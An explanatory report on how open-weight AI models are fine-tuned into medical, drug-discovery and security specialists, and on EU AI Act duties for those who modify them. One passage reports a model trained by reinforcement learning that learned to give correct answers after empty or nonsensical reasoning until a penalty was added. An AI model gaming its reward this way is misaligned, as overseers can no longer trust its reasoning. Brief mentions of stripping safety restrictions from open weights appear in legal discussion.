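# Fine-tuning open AI models into domain specialists, and the legal duties of those who modify them

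## How an open general model becomes a domain specialist

A domain specialist is an AI model adapted to perform especially well in one field, such as medicine, drug discovery or computer security. Most makers start with a general language model that its developer has published for download, and train it a little further on material from the field. This further training is called fine-tuning, and any model made by modifying another is called a derivative. Universities, software companies and large AI laboratories all make derivatives.

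The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. Under European Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification took more than one-third as much computing as training the original. Whether that threshold is right depends partly on what further training changes in a model and how much ability it adds.

### What the first training run leaves behind

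A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict how a piece of text continues. Developers first split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the large first training run, software feeds the model sequences of tokens, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. The run minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Pretraining a large model uses trillions of tokens.

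A model learns grammar, anatomy and much else by learning to predict text. It can only predict anatomy textbooks well if its weights encode a good deal of anatomy, and the same goes for law, chemistry and computer code. This training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but only continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. A shorter stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Developers often publish both versions, and a specialist model can start from either.

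Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and a model's training compute is the total count. A common rule of thumb estimates this total as 6 × N × D for a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and calculating the corrections afterwards takes about four more operations. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text, the rule gives 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training the same model later on 10 billion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth as much, because N is the same and the number of tokens is a thousandth as large.

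So little text can be enough because the model's weights already encode the language, the reasoning habits and much of the field's vocabulary, and further training only has to adjust them. Specializing a model in a field can likewise reduce the data it needs for a narrower task within that field. In *TxGemma*, Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned both Google's general Gemma 2 and a drug-discovery model they had made from it to predict serious adverse events in clinical trials. The drug-discovery model needed less than 10% of the training data to match the general one.

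### What open weights allow

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and train further. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it over the internet. They can give it instructions and sometimes pay to fine-tune it, but only on the developer's terms, and the developer can change or withdraw the model.

Google offers both hosted models (Gemini) and open ones (Gemma). Its *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), which describes medical models built from Gemma 3, recommends open models for health applications that need a frozen version for documentation and reliability, must run locally or offline, are sensitive to the cost of training and use, or require full control over adaptation. For users who want the best broad performance and have none of these constraints, it suggests Gemini.

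Security teams have another reason to use open models. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) at the network-equipment company Cisco list commercial providers' safety restrictions among the barriers that keep security professionals from using the most advanced models. They started from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Anyone with a copy of an open model can use all its capabilities without a provider blocking them, whatever their intentions.

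Meta and Google publish the weights of Llama and Gemma but not the text used to train them, so anyone who modifies one of these models lacks a full account of its training data.

### Ways of specialising a model

Continued pretraining keeps training the model to predict the next token, but on text from one field. It updates all the weights and mainly adds facts and vocabulary. It needs a large body of clean text, which can be hard to get. Kassianik and colleagues collected 4 TiB of raw web material on security and had under 25 GiB left after filtering. New text can also overwrite old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, so developers mix general material back in. When Google continued training MedGemma's language component, medical images had a weight of only 10% in the mixture.

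Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples that each pair a question with the answer the maker wants. It shapes how the model responds as well as what it can recall, and it needs thousands to millions of examples of decent quality. Wang and colleagues turned 66 public drug-development datasets into about 7 million training items. Each has an instruction, a few sentences of biochemical background, a question (such as whether a molecule passes from the blood into the brain) and a short answer. Human experts don't have to write the examples. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated about two million for a later Cisco model.

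If a program can check the results, a developer can train a model without example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This mostly changes how the model works through a problem, and it depends on a checker that is hard to fool. Yang and colleagues at first scored only the final answer, and their model increasingly gave correct answers after empty or nonsensical reasoning until they added a penalty for it. Google's team used reinforcement learning to train MedGemma on questions about simulated patient records. With only 42 patients in the training set, its accuracy on unseen records rose from 86.3% to 93.6%.

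Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Models keep their weights in large tables, or matrices. For each chosen matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers; at a thickness, or rank, of 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% of that. The maker therefore needs far less memory and can pass on the add-on as a small file, which works only with its base model. LoRA saves much less arithmetic, because every example still has to run through the whole frozen model. By the rule of thumb above, it removes roughly a third of the FLOP at most.

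Distillation trains a student model on the probabilities that a stronger teacher model assigns to possible next tokens, which carry more information than the one correct token. Distillation requires access to those probabilities, and the student's token count does not reflect the computing that the teacher uses. Sellergren, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* how they used distillation for Google's updated medical model. They sampled 256 of the teacher's candidate tokens at each position. Besides a large general teacher, they used teachers that they had trained on CT scans, MRI scans and tissue slides.

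Merging involves no training. It combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. The models must descend from the same base so that their weights correspond one to one. The aim is to combine one model's field knowledge with another's conversational skill. Merging takes very little computing, but the outcome is hard to predict. Yang and colleagues compared a merged security model from the Llama 3.1 line, Llama-Primus-Merged, with Meta's own assistant version of the same size. The merged model did far better at tracing software flaws to their underlying weakness (66.5% against 53.1%) but worse at identifying attackers' techniques in written reports (a score of 5.8 against 13.2).

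In practice, developers combine these methods. Cisco's reasoning model went through continued pretraining, then training on worked examples, then reinforcement learning. Training data doesn't have to start as text. For C2S-Scale, a family of cell-biology models built from Gemma, researchers write each cell as a list of gene names, ordered by how active the genes are, as Google Research's *Teaching machines the language of biology* explains. An ordinary language model can then train on these lists as if they were sentences.

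### What three specialists gained and lost

MedGemma covers medicine, TxGemma covers drug discovery, and Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B covers computer security. Their makers also published scores for the base models. The table shows results on a test from each field and a test of general knowledge. MedQA consists of four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. In CTIBench-RCM, a model must match the description of a known software flaw to the standard category of weakness behind it. MMLU covers 57 subjects from mathematics to law, and MMLU Pro is a harder version. Scores are percentages of correct answers unless the table gives another measure.

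| Specialist | Compared with | Field test | General test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | MedQA: 74.9 → 87.7 | MMLU Pro: 67.5 → 60.2 | *MedGemma Technical Report* |
| TxGemma-27B-Chat | Gemma 2 27B | 66 drug tasks: median relative gain of about 30% | MMLU: 75.4 → 73.9 | Wang and colleagues |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | CTIBench-RCM: 63.0 → 72.0 | MMLU: 61.7 → 59.3 | Kassianik and colleagues |
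| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | CTIBench-RCM: 53.1 → 75.3 | MMLU: 69.8 → 68.3 | Yang and colleagues |

MedGemma's gain on MedQA somewhat overstates the effect of its training. The 87.7 score includes test-time scaling, which uses extra computing when the model answers, and Google's later table lists the same model at 85.3. MedGemma had also trained on other questions from MedQA. On MedXpertQA, a harder medical test that Google kept out of the training data, the 27B model rose from 15.7 to 25.7 and the smaller 4B model only from 11.6 to 14.2.

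Gemma 3 4B graded images of diabetic eye disease correctly on a five-step scale 14.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. MedGemma 4B, its specialist version, was right 64.9% of the time, and it raised accuracy on images of tissue samples from 37.1% to 69.8%. It also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger hosted model, on both tasks. Google's team described MedGemma's losses on general tests as minor. That is fair for two of the three tests they ran, but a drop of more than seven points on MMLU Pro is not obviously minor.

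Sellergren and colleagues compared MedGemma 1.5 4B, the 2026 successor, with Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3 VL came out about half a year after Gemma 3, the base of MedGemma 1.5. MedGemma 1.5 scored higher on all seven tests of medical image classification, mostly by a wide margin, but lower on all six tests of medical text questions, including MedQA (69.1 against 76.8). Half a year of general progress had added more medical book knowledge than Google's medical training did. MedGemma 1.5 also lost some older skills as it gained the ability to work with three-dimensional scans and whole tissue slides. It scored lower than the first MedGemma 4B on PubMedQA, a test built on research abstracts (67.6 against 73.4), and on SLAKE, a set of questions about radiology images (59.8 against 72.3). Sellergren and colleagues partly attribute the lower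 SLAKE score to the test's crude scoring, which counts overlapping words.

TxGemma shows most clearly how much general ability narrow training can remove, because Wang and colleagues made two versions. They trained TxGemma-27B-Predict on drug data alone, and its MMLU score fell from 75.4 to 53.6. It also conversed less well when prompts departed from the expected format. They trained the Chat version in the table on the same total number of tokens, but with 30% drug data and 70% general instruction data. It kept nearly all its general ability, but performed worse than the Predict version on the drug tasks, with a median loss of about 11%. A modifier can therefore choose how much breadth to keep. The Predict version beat the best single-task programs on 26 of the 66 tasks and was better or within 10% on 50.

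The gains in security were uneven. The first Foundation-Sec-8B improved at threat intelligence, scored the same on CyberMetric, a test of general security knowledge, and fell slightly on another, SecBench (73.5 to 72.3). The reasoning version did better than Meta's assistant on eight of ten security tests. With only 8 billion parameters, it also scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on CTIBench-RCM (75.3 against 72.8). Against Qwen-3-8B, a newer general model of the same size with little or no security training, it won five of the ten tests and lost five, including all four that measure broad security knowledge. Yang and colleagues conclude that specialisation did not compromise general ability, but their figures show modest losses in competition mathematics (47.9 to 43.3) and in writing code (82.3 to 79.9), along with a large gain in how often an automated judge preferred the model's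 replies.

All these numbers come from the models' makers, who chose the tests and prompts, and Google's team warns that questions from older public tests may have leaked into the training data. Still, the pattern is similar across the three fields. Further training helped most with material the base model had seen little of, which included eye photographs, strings of symbols that represent molecules, and one scheme for classifying software flaws. It helped least with knowledge that the open web already covers, where a newer general model can erase the specialist's lead.

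### The parties in the chain

Four kinds of party handle such a model, from training to everyday use. The original developer trains the general model and releases it. A modifier is a separate party that changes the model without acting for the original developer. A product maker builds the model into a product, and a user works with that product. For Foundation-Sec-8B, the original developer is Meta and the modifier is Cisco. A software firm might then build the model into a tool that sorts security alerts, and an analyst at a bank might use the tool.

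*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defines modifiers more broadly. It distinguishes upstream developers from downstream developers, meaning anyone who modifies another actor's model by fine-tuning, scaffolding or other techniques. Scaffolding is software around the model, such as a search tool it can call, and leaves the weights unchanged. The paper treats those who use an unmodified model for a specific purpose as a separate group.

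Real cases do not always fit the four roles. Google made MedGemma and TxGemma from its own Gemma models, so neither has a separate modifier, although technically both are derivatives, like Cisco's model. C2S-Scale falls somewhere in between. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) presents its largest version as the product of a collaboration between Google and Yale University. The data sheet that accompanies the download, the van Dijk Lab's *C2S-Scale-Gemma-27B model card*, lists both the Yale lab and Google as authors.

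One party can also be both the modifier of a model and the maker of a product. Sellergren and colleagues state that nobody should deploy MedGemma 1.5 without the necessary clinical fine-tuning, and they offer it as a starting point for that work. A radiology software supplier that fine-tunes it for its own product takes on both roles, and the resulting model is a derivative of MedGemma 1.5, which is itself a derivative of another model.

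## What EU law asks of those who modify a model

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It has one set of rules for AI systems, meaning working products such as a chatbot or a scanning tool, and another for the general-purpose models inside them. A firm that fine-tunes an open model and sells a product with it has to check both. The rules for systems set out in some detail when a later firm takes over an earlier firm's duties. The rules for models barely cover this, so modifiers rely mostly on guidance from the European Commission, which enforces the model rules.

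### What the Act defines and what it leaves open

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and is suitable for many kinds of AI system. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before any release.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The example in the previous section, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, took nearly five times that much compute. However, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and a model below the threshold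 is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

In an earlier set of questions and answers, the European Commission explained that a model can be general-purpose even if its maker has fine-tuned it to be particularly good in one domain. Most of the specialists in the previous section kept their broad abilities, so the definition would still cover them. The drug-only version of TxGemma lost more than twenty points on a test of general knowledge, so it is closer to falling outside the definition.

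Under Article 3(3), a provider is a person or organisation that develops a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The model can be free of charge, as long as the provider supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, and the developer is the provider, not the company that runs the repository. The provider's location makes no difference. When several organisations build a model together, as Google and Yale did with C2S-Scale, the provider is usually the one that coordinates the project.

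Two recitals, the numbered explanations that precede a law's articles, deal with modified models. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties on their own. According to recital 97, general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Under recital 109, a modifier's duties as a provider should cover only the modification. For example, the modifier could add details of new training data to the existing documentation.

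Neither the recitals nor the articles of the AI Act specify how much someone must change a model before it becomes a new one with a new provider. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, starts from the same gap. On a strict reading, anyone who publishes a lightly fine-tuned model could become a provider. The Commission's guidelines, published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before providers' duties began to apply, include a section on this problem.

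### The Commission's test

On the European Commission's reading, someone who modifies a model counts as the provider of the new version only when the changes significantly alter how general or capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it poses. The Commission drew on the Blue Guide, the EU's handbook on product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. A systemic risk is one specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, for instance through harm to public health or security that can spread widely.

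A small firm can't easily measure whether a change is significant in this sense, so the Commission added an indicative criterion that only requires counting. Under it, the modifier is a provider if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. The criterion is paragraph 63 in the version that the Commission approved on 18 July 2025 but paragraph 60 in the adopted text, because the approved version mistakenly numbers three lines. The approved version's own cross-references use the lower number.

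The Commission set the threshold relative to the original model's training compute so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. A fixed number of FLOP would catch modest extra training on a very large model but miss extensive retraining of a small one. In the 6 × N × D rule of thumb from the previous section, the number of parameters, N, is the same for the original developer and for someone who trains the whole model further, so N cancels when we divide one compute figure by the other. Such a modifier therefore crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

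The Commission gives three reasons for expecting a significant change at this level. Authorities and firms that use the model may need to know about the change in its properties. A modification this large has probably used a lot of data, which matters for copyright. If the original is a systemic-risk model, its developer can't reasonably foresee what such a large modification will do to the risk. This implies that the original developer's risk assessment should already allow for smaller modifications. The Commission cites no measurements for these reasons, and describes the criterion as primarily forward-looking because few modifications would currently meet it.

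Many developers do not publish their training compute. A modifier may estimate it, and the guidelines tolerate an error of up to 30% in such estimates. If the modifier can neither find out the figure nor estimate it, a fixed number takes its place:

- For a systemic-risk model, the line is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²².

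These fallbacks are nearly always stricter than a third of the original model's actual training compute, because 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP are roughly where each class of model begins, and most models in each class used much more. In the example with 8 billion parameters, a third of the actual compute is 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, almost five times the fallback. A modifier therefore has a reason to find out the original figure.

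When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the customer supplies the data and the developer's service runs the fine-tuning, so it can be hard to tell which of them has modified the model. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and regards control over the weights as an important factor. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has complete control over its weights.

### What changed after the April 2025 draft

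Three months earlier, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which ran for a month from 22 April 2025, had proposed fixed thresholds that did not depend on the compute used to train the original model.

| Point | Draft, April 2025 | Guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark for a general-purpose model | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |
| Line for modifying an ordinary general-purpose model | About 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | One-third of the original's training compute |
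| Line for modifying a systemic-risk model | About 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | One-third of the original's training compute |
| Modification takes an ordinary model's total past 10²⁵ FLOP | Modifier becomes provider of a systemic-risk model if it knows, or should know, the original's compute | No separate rule for modifiers |
| Force of the line | Presumption | Indicative criterion |
| Original developer's own large modifications | Could produce a distinct model | Always part of the same model |

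The July version is much more lenient. The modification threshold rose about fiftyfold for the model with 8 billion parameters and fourfold for a systemic-risk model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Part of the increase comes from the higher threshold for general-purpose models. The European Commission explained that its earlier reference examples had included several models that academic and non-profit groups trained purely for research, and that these did not represent the models the Act should cover.

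The Commission also dropped the draft's rule on total compute, without explaining why. Suppose an original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a modifier adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total, 1.1 × 10²⁵, is above the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic-risk models. Under the draft, the modifier would have had to assess and reduce systemic risk. Under the July criterion it is not a provider, because it added only 22% of the original compute. The original developer, whose model stayed under the threshold, may never have had to assess systemic risk either, which is the situation the draft rule was meant to address.

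The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, wrote in the draft that it assumed no modification had yet significantly changed systemic risk. The July text omits that assumption and includes only the expectation that few modifications will meet the criterion.

### An indication or a condition

Under the guidelines, the test is whether the change is significant, and the one-third threshold is only indicative. The European Commission is firmer in its FAQ on the guidelines, where it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, so most fine-tuning will not bring providers' duties. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* likewise reported that modifiers fall under the rules only above one-third, and quoted a Commission spokesperson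 who did not want small modifications to bring undue burdens.

The difference matters when someone uses little computing power to change a model's capabilities substantially. Under the guidelines' wording, the modifier could be a provider, because the test is the effect on the model and the computing threshold is only an indication of that effect. Under the FAQ's wording, the modifier is not a provider.

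The text of the guidelines partly supports each reading. In defining a general-purpose model, the Commission said that a model can exceptionally qualify below the FLOP threshold or fail to qualify above it. It wrote no such sentence for modifiers, which suggests that it did not intend exceptions. But it did write that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary, and it could have called the one-third threshold a condition if it had meant one. The guidelines are the more considered document, and a court would probably start by asking whether the change was significant. For a firm well below one-third, though, the practical risk looks small, since the Commission would have to go back on what it told the public.

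Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) treat the significant-change test as the overarching rule in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a guest post by five compliance professionals. They warn that the compute threshold may miss modifications that need little computing but alter a model's risks, and they leave open whether such modifications bring any duties. They describe two ways for firms to handle the ambiguity. A cautious firm documents every adaptation, since any of them might make it a provider. A pragmatic firm assumes it is a provider only if it has clearly altered the model's behaviour, generality or risk, or passed the compute threshold. The pragmatic approach is cheaper, but the firm may need stronger arguments if someone challenges it.

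Endal and colleagues also cite a 2025 classification by the academics Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, in which fine-tuning, distillation and altering a model's weights to remove its restrictions usually count as substantial. Giving a model new instructions or connecting it to a document collection usually does not. Under this classification, far more modifiers would become providers than the Commission expects.

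### Duties above the line

A provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to:

- keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its test results, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give information to firms that build the model into their own systems;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who have reserved their rights;
- publish a summary of the training content;
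- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

A modifier's documentation has to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and summary only the data used for it. None of the five duties requires testing a model for dangerous skills or guarding against misuse. A firm that crossed the one-third line with an ordinary model would have to complete paperwork about its security or chemistry data, but not a safety assessment.

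Safety duties apply only to systemic-risk models. If a modifier becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the new version is a systemic-risk model too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model with standard methods and adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and attack.

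The modifier may argue in its notification that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. The modifier carries the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. It can't rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add, because the Commission treats those as ways of meeting the duties, not as grounds for exemption.

It is less clear whether recital 109 also limits the safety duties. In the draft, the European Commission stated that it did not, and that a modifier would have to do a new systemic-risk assessment of the whole modified model. The July guidelines apply the limit to the duties on documentation, copyright and the training summary. They also require modifiers of systemic-risk models to meet the systemic-risk duties, but do not mention the limit there. The FAQ describes the limit without distinguishing between models with and without systemic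 risk. The draft's position makes more sense in practice, because nobody can evaluate the risk of a modification separately from the model it has changed.

The Act exempts providers of some open-source models from part of these duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk. Exempt providers need not write the technical documentation, inform firms that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary, because publishing weights does not reveal much about training data.

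To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. According to the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. It may include safety terms that restrict dangerous uses if they are proportionate. The provider must also publish information on the model's architecture and use. It must not charge for the model directly or indirectly, for example by offering it only on its own paid platform, but it may sell optional support. Many open-weight models may therefore fall outside the exemption.

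### The original developer's own derivatives

The one-third criterion does not apply to the developer of the original model. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pretraining run, and it treats whatever the developer, or someone acting for it, does to the model afterwards as part of the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which compares the draft with the final text, lists this among the changes. Even if the developer used half the original compute or more on a modification, it would not have made a new model in the legal sense. It must still keep the documentation up to date and, for a systemic-risk model, assess risks throughout the model's life.

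On the Commission's reading, MedGemma and TxGemma are later stages of Google's own Gemma models, so Google's duties for Gemma extend to them. If Cisco had made them, it would be a modifier, and it would have no duties as a model provider if the modification used less than one-third of the original Gemma model's training compute.

The rule also affects deadlines. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines apply that later deadline throughout a model's life. On a literal reading, MedGemma 1.5 could also have until 2027, although it appeared in 2026, because Gemma 3 was on the market before August 2025.

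A modifier's position is less certain. Endal and colleagues point out that someone who substantially modifies an older model today may have legal duties immediately, while the original developer may not have to supply its own documentation until 2027.

### One firm, four situations

Suppose Portcullis, a small firm in Ghent, downloads an open-weight model, trains it further to find flaws in its customers' software, and publishes the result under its own name. The original model took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which makes it a general-purpose model but leaves it well below the systemic-risk threshold.

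If Portcullis trains on 10 billion tokens, it uses a thousandth of the original compute and stays far below the threshold. The original developer remains the provider of the original model and documents that model, but not Portcullis's changes. Under the FAQ, Portcullis has no duties as a model provider, so nobody has to document the security training. Under the guidelines, the Commission could still argue that the capabilities had changed significantly if the training had turned a model that could rarely find a flaw into one that found them reliably. In *General-purpose AI models*, the law firm CMS advises firms in this position to record why they think their modification is not material.

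Portcullis would become the provider of the modified model if it trained on more than about 3.3 trillion tokens. It would then have to document its changes and new data, adopt a copyright policy for that data and publish a summary of the data. The original developer's duties would not change. If Portcullis released its version free of charge under a qualifying open-source licence, it would need only the copyright policy and the summary.

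If Portcullis had been unable to learn or estimate the original model's compute, the fallback threshold would have applied, and Portcullis would have crossed it at about 700 billion tokens. If the original had been a systemic-risk model, crossing the threshold would also have brought duties on notification, evaluation, incidents and security, whatever the licence.

If the original developer makes the security version itself, there is no new model or new provider, however much computing power the training uses. The developer updates its documentation and, where necessary, its training summary. The same is true if the developer hires Portcullis to do the training on its behalf. Portcullis then counts as a contractor rather than a modifier, even though its engineers do the same work a modifier would.

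Finally, if Portcullis builds the model into a scanning tool and sells it, it becomes the provider of an AI system, whether or not it also provides a model. CMS describes a similar case in which a company lightly fine-tunes a general model and puts it into a branded chatbot. That company provides only the system, and the model duties stay with the original developer. If Portcullis had crossed the one-third line, it would provide both the model and the system, and under the guidelines the AI Office would also check the tool's compliance with the Act.

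Portcullis's duties for the tool depend on how it is used. According to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, most AI systems carry no duties; the Commission estimated the share at 85% when it drafted the law. A tool that interacts with people must inform them that they are dealing with an AI. The heavy duties apply to high-risk systems, and a tool that checks a company's own software for flaws is not obviously one of them.

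### High-risk systems and Article 25

The Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are used in particular ways in eight sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. The same applies to AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, register the system and supply instructions.

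Article 25 sets out when someone further down the chain takes over these duties. A firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name on one that is already on the market;
- modifies one substantially and it remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not foresee in its conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, adds that such a change may also have consequences for the original provider.

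If a recruitment agency bought the Portcullis tool and adapted it to grade code submitted by applicants for security jobs, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. The agency would have changed the tool's purpose to ranking applicants, which is a high-risk use, and this would make it a provider even if it had not trained the model at all. Under Article 25, provider status depends on what a system is for and how risky that use is, whereas the criterion for models depends on how much computing someone used. Endal and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the risk-based reasoning of Article 25 also applies to modified models. If it did, a fine-tune that used little computing but sharply raised a model's risk could make whoever did it a new provider.

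The high-risk duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's client note, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Systems already in service on the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The recruitment agency therefore has until December 2027. A radiology supplier that builds MedGemma 1.5 into a medical device probably has until August 2028, although medical device law already applies to it. The amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

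### Legal status and enforcement

The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, and it could reject the one-third threshold or the significant-change test behind it. Unless it does, the guidelines matter because the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models and has committed to basing its enforcement on them. It has also promised to review them as technology and practice develop.

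The Commission's publication page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates them to 18 July 2025, and they have probably not been revised since. A Mayer Brown note from 30 July 2026 dates them to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but the law firm more likely got the year wrong. The note describes the same 10²³ FLOP mark and open-source exemption as the 2025 text and mentions no change. An April revision is very unlikely because the Commission's page listed no later version in May 2026, and a July revision would have had to come out exactly a year after the original.

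Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce the rules for the first year. Under the timeline in its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

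CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises an FAQ in which the AI Office said it had worked mainly through technical talks with companies. The office expected these talks to intensify after August 2026 and planned to use its formal powers where the talks fell short.

Modifiers are unlikely to be early targets. The Commission's enforcement powers apply to providers, and it expected few modifiers to qualify. To act against a firm below the one-third compute threshold, the Commission would have to show that the firm's changes were significant enough to make it a provider, which would contradict its own FAQ. It would also have to know that the modified model exists. The guidelines require notification only for systemic-risk models, so a firm that estimates that its training used 5% of the original model's compute has no duty to report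 that estimate to anyone.

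## How far typical fine-tuning falls below one-third

A firm that used 5% of the original model's training compute to modify it would be unusual. Cisco used about 0.03% to make its security model, Foundation-Sec-8B. Anyone can check such figures with the two formulas in an annex to the European Commission's guidelines, though the formulas can give quite different answers for the same training run.

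### Two ways to estimate compute

The hardware method estimates compute as C = N × L × H × U. N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average fraction of that speed the chips reached. U is well below 1 because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from each other.

The architecture method multiplies the number of passes through the model during training by the number of operations in each pass, which it works out from the model's design. For a large dense language model, which uses all its parameters for every token, this gives the rule of thumb from the earlier sections, written here as 6 × P × D because N now stands for the number of chips.

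The Commission offers the short formula only for dense models. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token, so counting all of them would overstate its compute more than thirtyfold.

A firm may use either method or another, as long as it records its assumptions and believes the estimate falls within the 30% margin. For a modifier that trains the whole model, P cancels, so the one-third criterion becomes a comparison of token counts. A modifier that trains only a LoRA add-on does less arithmetic per token, so it would need up to 50% more tokens to reach one-third.

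### The numbers for Llama 3.1

Meta pretrained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, according to its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and the model card in NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct NeMo*. For the version with 8 billion parameters, the formula gives 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the one-third threshold is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Adapting the model on 5 billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold. A modifier would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it.

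The table repeats the calculation for the two larger models in the family. The last column shows how many tokens a modifier would need to cross the fallback line. The fallback doesn't apply to Llama, whose compute anyone can estimate, but it could apply to a model of the same size whose developer kept the token count secret.

| Model | Compute from tokens (FLOP) | Compute from chip hours at 50% utilisation (FLOP) | Tokens to cross one-third | Tokens to cross the fallback line |
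|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion | 0.7 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 5 trillion | 0.08 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 5 trillion | 1.4 trillion |

The one-third criterion treats the three models alike, as the Commission intended, but the fallback is strictest for those who modify large models that stay just under 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone adapting a 70B model whose training compute is unknown would cross the fallback threshold after about 80 billion tokens, 1/63 of what the one-third criterion would allow. That is still about sixteen times as much text as Cisco used.

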